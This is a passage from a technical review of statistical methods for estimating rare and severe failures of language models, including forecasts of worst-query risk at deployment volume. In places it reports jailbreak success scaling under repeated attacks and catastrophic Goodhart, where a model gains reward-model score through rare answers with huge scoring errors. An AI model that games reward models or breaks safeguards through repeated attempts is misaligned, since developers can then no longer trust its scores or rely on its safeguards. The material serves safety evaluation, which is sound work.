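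In an earlier study, Broadwater sampled 100 outputs per query and found that Gemma failed somewhat more often at higher temperatures. A second experiment used four models and about 225 queries. At temperature zero, 81.7% of the model-query pairs had no failures in three outputs, while several queries produced failures all three times. Sampling more outputs showed that models with similar benchmark scores differed by up to a factor of two in failure probability.

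Broadwater also reports that measured failure probabilities rise with the number of outputs and level off after 20 to 50. This is doubtful as a general effect, because the expected failure rate over independent outputs is the same for one output as for 100. The AIRBench rates at 5 and 150 outputs are consistent with this. The share of queries with at least one failure does rise with more outputs, and it is easily confused with the failure rate.

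Temperature can change both the average failure probability and how much it varies between queries. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions with one-word answers, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 at temperature 1.0. At temperature zero, the model always gives the likelier answer, so half the probabilities become 0 and half become 1. The average stays the same, but the variance between questions triples. If the probabilities are instead spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the average rises from 2/3 to 3/4. A test at temperature zero can therefore miss every query with a small failure probability, and Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

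### How the share of unfailed queries falls

For a single query, the chance of no failure in k outputs falls exponentially. The share of all queries that have not yet failed is the average of these curves:

S(k) = average of (1 − p)^k.

This average can fall far more slowly than any of the curves for individual queries. After k outputs, nearly all queries with p well above 1/k have failed at least once, so S(k) is roughly the share of queries with p below 1/k. For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, S(k) is exactly 1/(k + 1), so a tenth of the queries have not failed after 9 outputs and a hundredth have not failed after 99. If every query had p = 0.5, only about one in 1,000 would not have failed after 10 outputs.

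Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out when the decline follows a power law, k^(−b). They wrote about successes at mathematics problems and at breaking models' safety training, but the algebra is the same for failures. Suppose the density of p close to zero is C · p^(b−1). For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), so for large k

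S(k) ≈ ∫ e^(−kp) · C · p^(b−1) dp = C · Γ(b) · k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant here. They also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in k implies a power law in the density near zero. For a beta distribution the exponent b is α. With the α of 0.044 fitted to Qwen, each tenfold increase in outputs removes only about 10% of the remaining queries.

Such a power law describes the queries that are least likely to fail and gives no information about the most dangerous ones, so it does not show that the model's failures have a heavy tail. Llama 3 8B, one of the models that Schaeffer and colleagues analysed, showed no power law under repeated attacks because the attacks broke it on every harmful request within the sampling budget, leaving no group of nearly safe requests to slow the decline. If some queries never fail, S(k) instead levels off at their share,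 and no finite number of outputs can distinguish those queries from ones with a very small p.

Researchers had usually forecast the curve by drawing a straight line through the first few points on logarithmic axes. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) objected that the points are all calculated from the same outputs and differ in precision, and that a curve can look straight at small k and then bend. They fitted the beta-binomial model to 10,000 outputs in total and checked its forecasts against 10,000 outputs per query. Its forecasts were much closer to the real curve than those of the earlier methods. The model assumes independent attempts with a constant p, so it doesn't cover attackers who learn from each refusal.

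Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, avoid that assumption by predicting a lower bound on how many outputs a new query will take to produce its first unsafe one. If testing stops before a query fails, they treat the query like a patient who is still alive when a medical trial ends. The bounds hold for a chosen share of queries, such as 90%, even if successive outputs depend on each other, but the remaining queries may well include the most dangerous ones.

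### A false tail from sampling noise

Suppose that 10,000 queries all have a failure probability of exactly 0.01, and a tester samples each of them 100 times. The distribution across queries has no tail at all, but the observed rates look like this:

| Observed failure rate | Expected number of queries |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3,660 |
| 1% | 3,697 |
| 2% | 1,849 |
| 3% | 610 |
| 4% | 149 |
| 5% | 29 |
| 6% or more | 5 |

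The highest observed rate will be 6% or 7% about 92% of the time. A tester who treats the rates in the table as the true rates will report that a third of the queries never fail and that the worst is six or seven times as risky as the average. A confidence interval doesn't correct this error if the tester ignores that the query was chosen for its high observed rate. For 7 failures in 100 outputs, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 2.9% to 13.9%, which excludes the true value of 1%.

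This is the winner's curse, in which the top scorer tends to owe part of its score to luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured it when a language model rewrites its own instructions and a program keeps the rewrites that score well on a small test. On 600 questions not used for selection, the selected rewrites did worse than on the small test, by about as much as expected from sampling noise.

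The simplest remedy is to collect fresh outputs for the selected queries. If a query showed a 7% failure rate but its true rate is 1%, 1,000 new outputs will contain about 10 failures, which gives the correct estimate. The tester has to leave out the original 100 outputs, because including them would raise the estimate to 1.5%. Retesting the top 20 queries this way takes 20,000 outputs, only 2% of the first million. The highest of the 20 new rates will again be somewhat inflated, typically to about 1.6%, so a tester who wants to single out one query needs another round.

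Shrinkage corrects the estimates by pulling each one towards the average. The fitted Beta(α, β) is the prior, and the estimate for a query with X failures in k outputs is the posterior mean, (α + X)/(α + β + k). With the values fitted to Qwen's AIRBench results, a query with no failures in five outputs gets an estimate of 0.8% instead of 0%, and one with five failures gets 90% instead of 100%. When every query has the same p of 1%, a good fit makes α + β very large, so every estimate ends up near 1%. Tian and colleagues give the extreme case of many coins, each tossed twice. If the coins show two heads, two tails and one of each in the proportions expected of fair coins, even a coin that showed two heads is almost certainly fair.

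Shrinkage can also hide a real outlier. Suppose one of the 10,000 queries fails half the time and produces 50 failures in 100 outputs. A beta distribution that matches the first two moments acts like about 410 earlier outputs with four failures, and pulls the query's estimate from 50% down to 11%. Fresh outputs would again fail about half the time, so it makes sense to retest queries with unusual raw counts before relying on the shrunken estimates.

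The prior has to come from the whole set of queries. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) give each query its own independent beta prior and calculate the uncertainty about summaries such as the worst query's failure rate. This works well for small benchmarks with many outputs per query. But if each of the 10,000 identical queries had its own uniform prior, the estimated failure rate for the worst one would be around 14%, twice the raw figure, because the calculation adds new uncertainty to every query and then takes the maximum.

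A tester can also model the noise directly. The variance of the observed rates is, on average,

variance of p + (average of p(1 − p)) / k.

For the identical queries, the noise term is 0.000099, which accounts for all the observed variance. To check the worst query as well as the variance, the tester can repeatedly simulate 10,000 queries that all share the observed average failure rate and record the highest rate in each simulation. Noise alone could easily produce an observed maximum of 7%, but it could not produce one of 50%.

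### More queries or more outputs per query

When the aim is to estimate the failure rate and new queries cost nothing, one output per query is best. With n queries and k outputs each, the variance of the estimate is the expression above divided by n. For a fixed total of T = nk outputs, it equals

[k · (variance of p) + average of p(1 − p)] / T,

which is smallest at k = 1. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a different kind of measurement. The difference matters in practice. On a general-knowledge benchmark, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same budget on more questions first.

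New queries often do cost something, for example when an expert has to write them or build a simulated environment for an agent. If a new query costs c times as much as an output, and ρ is the correlation between outputs to the same query, the best number of outputs per query is

k = √(c · (1 − ρ)/ρ).

With c = 100 and ρ = 0.1, that is 30. If the tester has no more queries, sampling more outputs per query still helps, but only up to a limit. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, two outputs per question cut the variance by a third compared with one, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds.

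To learn how failure probabilities vary, the tester needs repeated outputs for at least some queries. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) estimated the average result over five planned runs of each of 880 programming tasks. They used 1,100 outputs, running every task once and a random 220 of them a second time. When the two runs of a task rarely disagreed, they could infer that the unseen runs would rarely disagree either. Their confidence intervals were narrower than those from sampling runs uniformly at random for 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6%.

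Random repeats are wasteful when failures are rare. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, 220 repeated queries would contain about 0.2 failures. It is far more efficient to resample the queries that failed. A query enters this group with probability p, so the average failure probability within the group is

(average of p²) / f.

If a query's first output fails, the chance that a second output also fails is 0.001 for model A, 1 for model B and about 0.37 for model C, in which one query in 1,000 fails half the time. After 10,000 queries with one output each, about ten will have failed, whether the model is A or B. Collecting 100 more outputs for each of those ten queries increases the total number of outputs by only 10% and is enough to tell A from B.

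Resampling the queries that have already failed cannot reveal failures in the others, and methods for dividing the remaining budget differ in how they treat those others. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of evaluation, recommends a short pilot, then sampling each query in proportion to its estimated standard deviation. This works badly when failures are rare. After a pilot of five outputs per query on AIRBench, Qwen's 4,923 clean queries would all have an estimated standard deviation of zero and get no further outputs, so the tester would find none of the 790 hidden failures. Kazdan and colleagues instead concentrate on the queries that have failed least, because those determine how S(k) behaves at large k. In their theoretical analysis, the best allocation for a given k is proportional to √(p · (1 − p)^(2k−1)), which is highest at p = 1/(2k).

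Kher and colleagues next sample the query whose output is expected to most reduce uncertainty about a summary, such as the number of queries above a threshold. This method needed 43–44% fewer outputs on two agent benchmarks, but saved almost none on a set of 100 harmful requests, because the model refused nearly all of them so consistently that no query needed more samples than the others.

The wording of a query can also help predict hidden failures. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the five-output results and used it to rank the clean queries by predicted risk. The top tenth contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's, compared with 10% for a random choice. Ranking queries by their similarity to ones that had already failed worked almost as well for Qwen. Most hidden failures still lay outside the top tenth, so a tester who wants to estimate how many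 remain has to resample some clean queries at random.

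## Testing whether a tail is heavy

The average harm per failure means little if one rare failure can do more harm than all the others combined. Whether that can happen depends on how fast the survival function falls at high values. A sample shows how the function falls only over the range it covers, so any claim about higher values rests on an assumption.

### Light, heavy and power-law tails

Let S(x) be the fraction of outputs whose severity exceeds x. An exponential tail falls by the same factor for each extra unit of x. A tail is heavy if it falls more slowly than every exponential, a condition that Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write as

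e^(tx) · S(x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

Any other tail is light. A power-law tail is a heavy tail that falls roughly as

S(x) ≈ C · x^(−α) for large x,

where α is the tail index. Doubling x then divides S(x) by 2^α, so a smaller index means a heavier tail.

The mean is finite only if the tail index α is above 1, and the variance only if α is above 2. If α is 1 or less, the sample average keeps rising as the sample grows. If α is between 1 and 2, the average converges, but slowly. At α = 1.5, its typical error shrinks as n^(−1/3) instead of the usual n^(−1/2), so reducing the error tenfold takes 1,000 times as many outputs instead of 100 times.

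Some heavy tails are lighter than any power law and have a finite mean and variance. Examples are the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value is normally distributed, and the stretched exponential, e^(−x^c) with c between 0 and 1. The table gives the ratio of the value that one output in a million exceeds to the value that one in 1,000 exceeds. A tester who has seen 1,000 outputs would need this ratio to guess the worst of a million.

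| Distribution | Tail | One-in-a-million value ÷ one-in-1,000 value |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0 | light | 1.5 |
| Exponential | light | 2 |
| Stretched exponential, c = 0.5 | heavy | 4 |
| Log-normal, standard deviation of the logarithm 1 | heavy | 5.3 |
| Power law, α = 3 | heavy | 10 |
| Power law, α = 2 | heavy, infinite variance | 32 |
| Power law, α = 1 | heavy, infinite mean | 1,000 |

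In all the heavy-tailed examples, a very large total usually comes from one extreme value. If two failures together cause far more harm than expected, one of them probably accounts for nearly all of it.

### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem goes back to Fisher, Tippett and Gnedenko, as *EAGLE* (2026), a paper on detecting industrial defects, recounts. Take the maximum of n independent values and rescale it as n grows. If its distribution settles down, the limit must have the form

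G(x) = exp[−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)],

where the number ξ sets the shape. *Extreme Binary Classification* (2026) compares this result to the central limit theorem, which does the same for averages.

The formula covers three shapes. Power-law tails lead to the Fréchet shape, with ξ = 1/α. Distributions with a finite upper limit usually lead to the Weibull shape, with ξ below 0. Normal, exponential and log-normal values all lead to the Gumbel shape, exp(−e^(−x)), with ξ = 0. Evidence that ξ is above 0 therefore supports a power law, but evidence that ξ is near 0 does not show that a tail is light, because the log-normal has a heavy tail while the normal and exponential don't.

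A maximum uses only one value per sample, so testers usually work with all the values above a high threshold u. For most common distributions, the amounts by which they exceed u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

Here β sets the scale, and ξ is the same as before. At ξ = 0 the right-hand side becomes e^(−y/β), and for negative ξ the distribution ends at u + β/|ξ|. Junike and Oesting (2025), in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*, apply this formula to the errors of networks that price financial options. Their method always gives a negative ξ, so it assumes that the errors have an upper limit. Michelucci and Venturini (2025), in *New Statistical Framework for Extreme Error Probability in High-Stakes Domains*, recommend extreme value theory for estimating worst-case errors in machine learning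 generally. According to *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), the drawback is that only a small part of the sample contributes to the estimate.

### Heaviness depends on the scale

A failure probability cannot exceed 1, so its distribution across queries has no heavy upper tail. The elicitation score, −log(−log p), stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. It is −1.9 for p = 0.001, 0.4 for p = 0.5 and 4.6 for p = 0.99. Suppose the fraction of queries with a score above s falls as C · e^(−as), which is an exponential tail. The exponential of the score is 1/(−log p), and

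P(1/(−log p) > y) = P(score > log y) = C · y^(−a).

This is a power law with tail index a. So for the same queries, the elicitation score has a light tail and 1/(−log p) has a heavy one, while p itself cannot exceed 1. The power law only describes how queries become rarer as p approaches 1. With a = 2, for example, queries with p above 0.99 are about 110 times rarer than queries with p above 0.9. Forecasts of the worst query rely on the elicitation score having an exponential tail.

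Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, apply a similar transformation to quality scores r between 0 and 1. They estimate a tail index for 1/(1 − r), so a "heavy" tail in their sense means that many answers score close to the maximum. Their estimates from 1,024 answers to each of 500 prompts varied widely between prompts, and they warn that estimates from fewer than 50 answers can be noisy.

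Costs, delays and lengths are measured in units people care about, so it makes sense to test for a heavy tail in those units. The logarithm of a power-law cost has only an exponential tail, but an operator pays in dollars. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Converting its profits to a bounded score would remove the heavy tail, but also any incentive to account for huge losses.

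Most real quantities have an upper limit, such as the maximum length a developer sets for answers. *Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world* (2010) distinguishes soft truncation, where the limit is too high for the sample to reach, from hard truncation, where many values reach it. Suppose costs follow S(x) = x^(−1.5) from $1 up to a limit of $1 million. A test of 10,000 outputs would almost never reach the limit, so its results would look like those from a power law with no limit. A service with a billion queries a day would reach it about once a day.

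### From a sample to a tail index

A tester can start by plotting log S(x) against x. An exponential tail gives a straight line, a lighter tail bends downwards and a heavy tail flattens out. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) recommends this plot for the errors of models that score answers. Plotting log S(x) against log x instead turns a power law into a straight line with slope −α. The far end of either plot is unreliable. In a sample of 10,000, the largest value is plotted at a survival probability of about one in 10,000, but the true probability of exceeding it could easily be from 0.025 to 3.7 in 10,000.

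The next step is to choose a threshold. A low one lets in ordinary values that don't follow the shape of the tail, while a high one leaves too few values to measure. Above a threshold u, the logarithm of X/u in an exact power law has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The Hill estimator is the average of these logarithms over the k largest values, with the next largest value as the threshold:

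estimate of 1/α = (1/k) · [log(X₁/X₍ₖ₊₁₎) + … + log(Xₖ/X₍ₖ₊₁₎)],

where X₁ is the largest value, X₂ the next largest, and so on. The standard error of the resulting tail index is about α/√k.

Suppose a tester records the costs of 10,000 outputs. The 51st largest cost is $100, and the 50 larger ones give an estimated tail index of 2. The standard error is 2/√50, or 0.28, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 2.6. The variance is finite only if the index is above 2, so the tester can't tell from this sample whether it is finite. Even with an estimate of 2.2, the tester would need about 465 values above the threshold to exclude 2 from the interval. If the threshold had to stay at the top 0.5% of costs, that would take 93,000 outputs.

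The uncertainty grows quickly beyond the data. The estimated probability of a cost above x is (k/n) · (x/u)^(−α). For $10,000 and an index α of 2, this is one in two million, or 500 such failures a day at a billion queries a day. An index of 1.4 would give about 7,900 a day, and an index of 2.6 about 32.

These figures assume a power law. The generalized Pareto distribution also allows exponential and bounded tails, and the standard error of its usual maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k. If the fit gives ξ = 0.5 from the same 50 values, which also corresponds to an index of 2, the 95% interval for the index runs from about 1.1 to 12. The lower end is close to 1, where the mean becomes infinite, while a tail with an index of 12 is hard to tell from an exponential one in a sample of this size. The Hill estimate also changes when a constant is added to every value. If the operator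 added a $100 handling fee to every cost in the example, the estimate would rise from 2 to about 3.3, although the tail index would still be 2. The generalized Pareto estimate of ξ would not change.

Varying the threshold is a good check because the estimate for a true power law does not change. The next table gives the index the Hill estimator would produce from a very large sample.

| Values used | Power law, α = 2 | Log-normal | Exponential |
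|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Top 1% | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.0 | 3.6 | 7.8 |

At the top 10%, the log-normal looks just like a power law with an index of about 2. At the top 1%, the index rises to 3.0. With 10,000 outputs, the standard error at the top 1% is 0.3, so the rise would be just about detectable. With 1,000 outputs, the standard error would be 0.9, and the rise could easily be chance. The Hill estimator produces an index for any data, even from a light tail. In *Heavy Tailed Distributions in Finance* (2015), simulated values with an exponential tail gave Hill estimates that seemed to indicate a very heavy tail.

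The tester should also fit other families, such as the exponential, log-normal and power law, to the values above the threshold and compare how probable the data are under each. With 50 values, several families will often fit about equally well, so a good power-law fit does not rule out the others. Related outputs reduce the effective sample size here too. If the values are failure rates estimated from a few outputs per query, sampling noise can also produce high values that look like a tail.

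A ceiling on the scoring scale can ruin the fit. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) fitted the generalized Pareto distribution to toxicity scores from Detoxify, a program that rates text from 0 to 1. For the top 1% of answers from one model, ξ came out near −1, the value for scores spread evenly up to a limit, because the scores had piled up just below 1. A complaint about live television with a single swear word scored at least 0.995, which left little room on the scale for anything worse.

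### What no sample can rule out

Suppose F is a distribution of costs that never exceed $100, and each output has a one in a million chance of drawing its cost from another distribution, G:

H = 0.999999 · F + 0.000001 · G.

The probability that 10,000 outputs include no cost from G is 0.999999^10,000, or 99%. In that case the sample looks exactly like one from F, whether G has an infinite mean or stops at $200. If a test wrongly reports a heavy tail for F 5% of the time, it will report one for H at most about 6% of the time. A larger sample can still miss a rarer component. With 100 million outputs, a component with a weight of one in ten billion also has a 99% chance of being absent.

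Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, turned this kind of argument into a theorem about the mean. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, lists its conditions: every distribution in the set has a finite mean, every number is the mean of one of them, and mixing any two gives another in the set. Under these conditions, no finite sample can produce a useful confidence interval for the mean. Chen's notes extend this to upper limits on the mean of a quantity that cannot be negative, such as cost. For example, if one output in a million comes from G and each of those costs $10 million, G adds $10 to the average cost per output, but 99% of samples of 10,000 contain no output from G.

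According to *A More Robust t-Test* (2020), the result holds even if the variance is finite and the averages of all powers of the variable exist, but it can be avoided if the values have known upper and lower limits. If no output can cost more than $1 million, and none of 10,000 outputs cost anything, the rule of three limits the average cost to $300 per output. This limit is valid, but at a billion queries a day it allows losses of $300 billion a day.

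### What assuming a family gains

Testers who want a more precise answer usually assume that the data come from a particular family of distributions. *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (Ahn, Juneja and colleagues, Winter Simulation Conference, 2025) shows how much data this saves. To estimate a tail probability p to within 10% of its true value with 95% confidence, a tester who counts the values beyond the limit needs roughly 480/p samples, or 480 million when p is one in a million. If the distribution is known to be exponential, or a power law with a known starting point, the paper's formula gives about 154,000 instead.

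Assuming a formula for the distribution reduces the number of samples needed, because all the data can be used to estimate one parameter and the tail can then be calculated from the formula. For an exponential or a power law, the number of samples needed to estimate an event of probability p grows with the square of log(1/p), so rarer events require few extra samples. For a normal distribution with a known variance, it grows only with log(1/p).

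Assuming a generalized Pareto tail is more cautious, but it can require more data than counting. Ahn and colleagues found this for probabilities of one in a million or higher, even when the data came from a generalized Pareto distribution. When they tried a distribution whose tail only approximately follows a power law, none of their thresholds gave an estimate within 10% of a probability of about one in a million, even after more than a billion samples.

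Their target of 10% is strict, and they tested only one way of fitting, which combines the Hill estimator with an estimate of the mean. A tester who only needs the right order of magnitude might get it from a fit with far fewer samples. Counting also gives no estimate for values beyond the largest in the sample. But these results support counting when a tester can draw enough samples to do it.

Assuming the wrong family of distributions can distort a tail estimate far more than having a small sample. Ahn and colleagues describe a data set with mean 10 and variance 2. A normal distribution fitted to it gives a probability of about 4 in a million for a value above 16.3, while a generalized Pareto distribution gives a probability about 1,000 times as high. According to *Lower bounds to the accuracy of inference on heavy tails* (2014), estimation is straightforward once one assumes a suitable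 family, but there is usually no reliable way to check whether the data belong to it.

### ErrorQuake

Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, tried to measure the severity tails of 21 open models. Each model answered 10,000 factual questions that another model had written, and pairs of language-model judges rated the answers from 0 (correct) to 4 (a major fabrication) in steps of half a point. Wang then fitted a formula from earthquake research,

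log₁₀ N(m) = a − b · m,

where N(m) is the number of errors with severity m or more. Each extra point of severity divides the number of errors by 10^b, so a smaller slope b means more severe errors relative to mild ones. The fit uses only errors above a cutoff, which a program chose separately for each model.

| Model | Slope b (95% interval) | Cutoff | Errors at or above it | Best-fitting family |
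|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.60 (0.58–0.61) | 0.5 | 5,548 | stretched exponential |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.89 (0.80–1.00) | 2.5 | 171 | truncated power law |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.95 (0.91–1.00) | 2.0 | 965 | stretched exponential |
| Ministral-14B | 0.99 (0.91–1.09) | 2.5 | 231 | stretched exponential |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.15 (1.06–1.25) | 3.0 | 301 | stretched exponential |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1.25 (1.06–1.45) | 3.0 | 41 | exponential |

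The slope is an exponential decay rate, not a tail index. Earthquake magnitudes are logarithms, so an exponential tail in magnitude means a power law in the energy released. Nobody knows how much harm a point of severity represents. If each additional point meant ten times as much harm, harm would follow a power law with index b up to the top of the scale. With b = 0.9 and no top to the scale, the mean harm would be infinite. If each additional point only doubled the harm, the index would be about 3.0, and the variance would be finite.

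The paper's title calls these distributions heavy-tailed, but Wang concedes that a scale with eight levels of error cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense. Wang uses the term for severity distributions that fall more slowly than an exponential. A stretched exponential fitted best for 13 models, a truncated power law for four, and an exponential for four. A pure power law was not the best fit for any model. Wang counts the 17 models without an exponential best fit as heavy-tailed, but a stretched exponential can also fall faster than an exponential, when its exponent c is above 1.

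The counts suggest that this is what happened. In an earlier run of 4,000 questions, Llama-3.1-8B made 383 errors with a severity of 2 or more, 100 of 2.5 or more, 39 of 3 or more, two of 3.5 or more and none of 4. If the tail were exponential, each step up in severity would remove about the same share of the remaining errors, and if it were heavy, that share would shrink. The actual shares were 74%, 61%, 95% and 100%. For all 14 dense models (those that use all their parameters for every word), the slope was also steeper when Wang started the fit at 1.5 than at 0.5, whereas a heavy tail would make it shallower. The scale's upper limit explains some of this, and the judges' reluctance to use its highest levels may also contribute.

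Wang's main finding is that models with similar error rates can have different slopes. On scores adjusted to human ratings, 85 of the 210 pairs of models had error rates within five percentage points and slopes whose intervals did not overlap. In the leading example, both models had an error rate of 58.6%, but DeepSeek-V3.2 had a slope of 0.66 in the earlier run and Ministral-14B had a slope of 1.12. Yet they made almost exactly the same number of errors with a severity of 3 or more, about 4,260 per million questions. At 2.5 or more, Ministral made more errors, 18,291 against 11,028, although its higher slope implies a lighter tail. Different cutoffs probably explain much of the gap in slope.

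The relationship between slope and model size also depends on the cutoff. With the program's cutoffs, larger dense models had smaller slopes (a rank correlation of −0.56), which would mean relatively more severe errors. With a cutoff of 1.5 for every model, the correlation was +0.84. Wang considers both results real and attributes them to different parts of the distribution. In the full results, however, all six models with a cutoff of 3.0 have slopes above 1.03, and the two with a cutoff of 0.5 have the lowest slopes, so the ranking partly reflects each model's cutoff.

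Extrapolation also failed. Wang fitted slopes to errors on easy questions and used them to predict the number of errors of severity 3 or higher on hard ones. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 for four of the 21 models and too low for the other 17. The slopes on easy and hard questions were similar on average, but hard questions produced more errors at every severity level.

The judges' labels are another reason to doubt the absolute numbers. In a pilot with 100 answers, a human expert agreed with only 18% of the judges' ratings of 2.5 or more. In a larger study, three people rated 519 answers, and the resulting ranking of models by slope closely matched the judges' ranking (a correlation of 0.89). This supports the judges' ranking but doesn't establish that the tails are heavy.

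### Reward-model scores

Kwa and colleagues had earlier looked for heavy tails in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They treat the score as the answer's true value plus an error. Developers usually penalise the language model for drifting from its original behaviour, hoping to limit the damage from these errors. Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail if the error has a heavy tail. The language model can then achieve an arbitrarily high average score by occasionally producing an answer with an enormous error, while barely drifting and becoming no more useful. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

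They then looked for such tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B, gave scores that looked roughly normal for 16,000 texts written by a Llama model, but its scores for 30,000 random strings were ambiguous. The Hill estimate of 1/α for those strings was about 0.2 at high values, which implies a tail index α of about 5, but it fluctuated with the threshold. The other reward model's scores for random strings looked roughly normal.

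Because random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, Kwa and colleagues also ran a program that searches for high-scoring strings. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the Llama model would produce it with a probability of about e^(−1340). They concluded that the scores were consistent with a light tail. They also noted that the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible strings, and that a light tail in the scores suggests, but doesn't prove, a light tail in the errors.

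Later work studied best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that if the scores' tail is no heavier than a stretched exponential, the gain in score can grow no faster than a power of log N. This bound rules out the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart for best-of-N selection.

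Light tails do not make the selection safe, though. As *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) explains, what matters is whether right or wrong answers dominate the highest scores. Suppose both have normally distributed scores, and right answers score higher on average by μ but wrong ones have a standard deviation larger by σ. The best wrong answer then catches up with the best right one at roughly

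N = exp(μ² / (2σ²)).

With μ = 1 and σ = 0.3, that happens at about 260 answers.

A heavy tail can also be harmless over the range tested. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, errors with tail indices from 2.5 to 6 made the quality of the selected answer rise and then fall as the number of sampled answers grew to 512. With an index of 30, which is still heavy by definition, quality was still rising at 512. They also prove a version of the impossibility argument for this setting and warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of answers sampled.

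On real data, Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model. In six of them, all involving writing code, the highest-scoring eighth of the answers was worse than average. They then tried to predict where limiting N would improve results, and rated the predictions on a measure where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. Predictions based on the spread of scores in the tail, which requires no labels, got only 0.36, while those based on checking whether the top-scoring answers were correct got 0.98.

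## Forecasting the worst failures at deployment volume

A developer who has tested 1,000 queries and expects a million in use needs to know about queries 1,000 times rarer than the worst one in the test. Estimating their risk from any sample requires an assumption about the tail. Jones and colleagues assume that the highest failure probability among the queries rises along a predictable curve as the number of queries grows. They measure the start of that curve on the ten riskiest queries in the evaluation sample and extend it to the deployment volume.

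This approach can give a warning before anything has failed. A query that fails once in 10,000 outputs and one that fails once in ten billion would both look safe in a test that samples one output from each. But if the riskiest of 1,000 queries fails once in 10,000 outputs, the riskiest of a million may well fail much more often.

### The Gumbel-tail method

The method is named after the Gumbel distribution, which in extreme value theory approximates the maximum of a large sample from many kinds of distributions. The method has five steps.

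1. Draw m queries from the query distribution and estimate the failure probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to the elicitation score, ψ = −log(−log p).
3. Rank the scores and give the i-th highest an estimated survival probability of i/(m + 1). The highest of 999 scores, for example, counts as the one-in-1,000 score.
4. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores by least squares. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
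5. Find the score at which the line reaches a survival probability of 1/n, where n is the deployment volume, and convert it back to a probability.

The last step gives a score of −(log n + b)/a. If Q(n) is the corresponding failure probability, which one query in n should exceed, then

−log Q(n) = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a).

Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor, 10^(1/a), which is below 1.

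Fitting a straight line means assuming that the elicitation score has an exponential tail. Jones and colleagues motivate this by analogy with training, where a language model's average −log p for the correct text falls as a power of the amount of training. Trying more queries is a little like training for longer. The analogy is loose, so the case for the method depends mainly on how accurate its forecasts are.

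### A worked example

Suppose that in a test of about 1,000 queries, the one-in-100 query has a one-in-a-million chance of failing and the one-in-1,000 query has a one-in-10,000 chance. Drawing the line through these two points, instead of fitting it to ten, keeps the arithmetic simple. Between them, −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Each further tenfold increase in rarity lowers it by a third again, to 6.1 at one in 10,000 and 4.1 at one in 100,000. These values correspond to failure probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%.

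If the one-in-1,000 query instead had a failure probability of one in 1,000, −log p would halve with each tenfold increase, and the forecast for the one-in-100,000 query would be about 18%.

| Query | Original test | One input changed |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 (measured) | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| One in 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| One in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| One in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% | 18% |
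| One in a million (forecast) | 6.5% | 42% |

A sample of 1,000 queries contains only about one query as risky as the one-in-1,000 query, so a change like this could easily be due to chance. Fitting the line to ten scores reduces the influence of the highest one, but that score still has a lot of leverage because it lies at the end of the line.

### Three forecasts from one line

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities.

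Worst-query risk is the highest failure probability among n queries. It is the natural quantity to forecast if an attacker who finds the worst query can reuse it. The forecast is Q(n), the failure probability that one in n queries reaches on average. The actual maximum depends on which queries arrive, and there is a 37% chance that none of the n queries reaches Q(n), so even a perfect estimate of Q(n) would sometimes miss the maximum by a wide margin.

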